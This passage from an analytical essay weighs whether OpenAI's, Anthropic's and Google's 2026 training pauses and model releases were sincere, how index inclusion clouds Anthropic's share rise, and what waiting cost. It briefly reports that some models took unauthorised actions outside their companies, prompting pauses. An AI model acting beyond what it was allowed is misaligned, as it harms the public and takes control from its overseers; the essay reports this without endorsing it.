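### Launches and rivals

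Both companies kept releasing models during the months in which they called for slower development. *The Washington Post* pointed this out in the autumn, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Tech Trenches suspects a pattern of warnings accompanying product launches and fundraising, but admits it cannot prove that anyone planned the timing. Anthropic also releases models so often that almost any essay would fall close to a launch.

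The launches are better evidence of what the company was willing to give up. It announced a hold on new general releases only after the listing, when the models it needed for the coming months were already on sale. A hold in early November would have cost it more, because investors were then deciding what to pay for its shares.

Google did not announce a comparable pause. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, and its head of AI, Hassabis, had endorsed pacing. Google's releases show that OpenAI and Anthropic could expect a competitor to keep releasing models while they waited. The releases do not prove that the endorsement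 was insincere, because a company can support a joint slowdown and still refuse to slow down by itself.

### Why the share price is hard to interpret

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent to $106.45 on 30 November, WPXI reported. Investors may have approved of the delay, or at least not minded it, but MSCI, which compiles lists of shares known as indexes, was also adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the end of that day's trading.

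Many investment funds promise to copy an index, so when a company joins it, they have to buy its shares, whatever they think of its plans. They buy at about the closing price. Other traders know the date in advance and often buy earlier, hoping to sell to the funds at a profit. Anthropic's shares might therefore have risen sharply that day even if Amodei had published nothing.

Isolating the essay's effect would require knowing how much the shares would have risen without it. If index purchases alone would have raised them by 5 per cent, the essay and any other news added about 10 per cent. If index purchases would have raised them by 20 per cent, that news lowered them by about 3 per cent. Nobody can observe which was true. The shares were already up about 7 per cent that morning, but this doesn't settle the question because some traders would have been buying ahead of the funds.

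Investors could also have learned of the delay from the October prospectus, so part of its effect should already have been in the price. They may also have liked other news in the essay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own wherever it could, and that Claude had sped up this work. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, Mynavi News reported, which suggests some investors read the essay as a sign of how capable Claude had become. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors tolerate slowing, and it can't be used to estimate how much the delay affected the price.

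### Did any pause come before an incident?

OpenAI held back GPT-2 before anything went wrong, and Anthropic did the same with Claude in 2022 and Mythos in 2026. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before its release could harm the public, although this followed a summer of accidents with other models.

The first training pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic are known to have made in 2026 came after their models had taken unauthorised actions outside the companies. OpenAI's test results for Astra gave it another reason to pause in August, and might have led to a pause even without the attack. But Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported Brockman's account of how OpenAI responded to the attack itself, by halting a quarter of its production engineering projects to work on security.

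Anthropic's November delay is the only one of these training pauses for which the company denied any link to an incident. Amodei called it proactive (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). It was proactive in the sense that no new accident forced it, but it came four months after the July incidents. By then, Anthropic had learned how much work its security needed, and Democrats who had campaigned against technology companies had just won Congress. We can't tell whether Anthropic would have delayed the run if the July incidents hadn't happened.

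### Did waiting cost any company its position?

Google is the clearest case of a company that lost ground by waiting. It had a capable chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but most people came to associate the technology with OpenAI. Google was competing for first place again by 2026, but it had an enormous advertising business to pay for its recovery. A smaller company might not have survived long enough to catch up.

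Anthropic did recover without such a business. Four years after holding back Claude, it was worth more than $1 trillion, and its revenue kept rising after the four-month delay to Mythos. This growth shows that Anthropic could afford to wait, though it might have grown faster without the delays.

OpenAI said that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost" but did not say how large. Anthropic paused some of its own training over the same summer, which may have kept the two companies from losing much ground to each other but did not protect them from Google. If Gemini 4 Neon was as good at coding as Google claimed, Google may have gained from the pauses, though it might have reached the same position anyway.

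In December it was too early to judge Anthropic's latest delay. Pretraining comes months before a model goes on sale, so customers will not notice anything missing until well into 2027. By then Google or OpenAI may have released something better, or may have paused for their own reasons.
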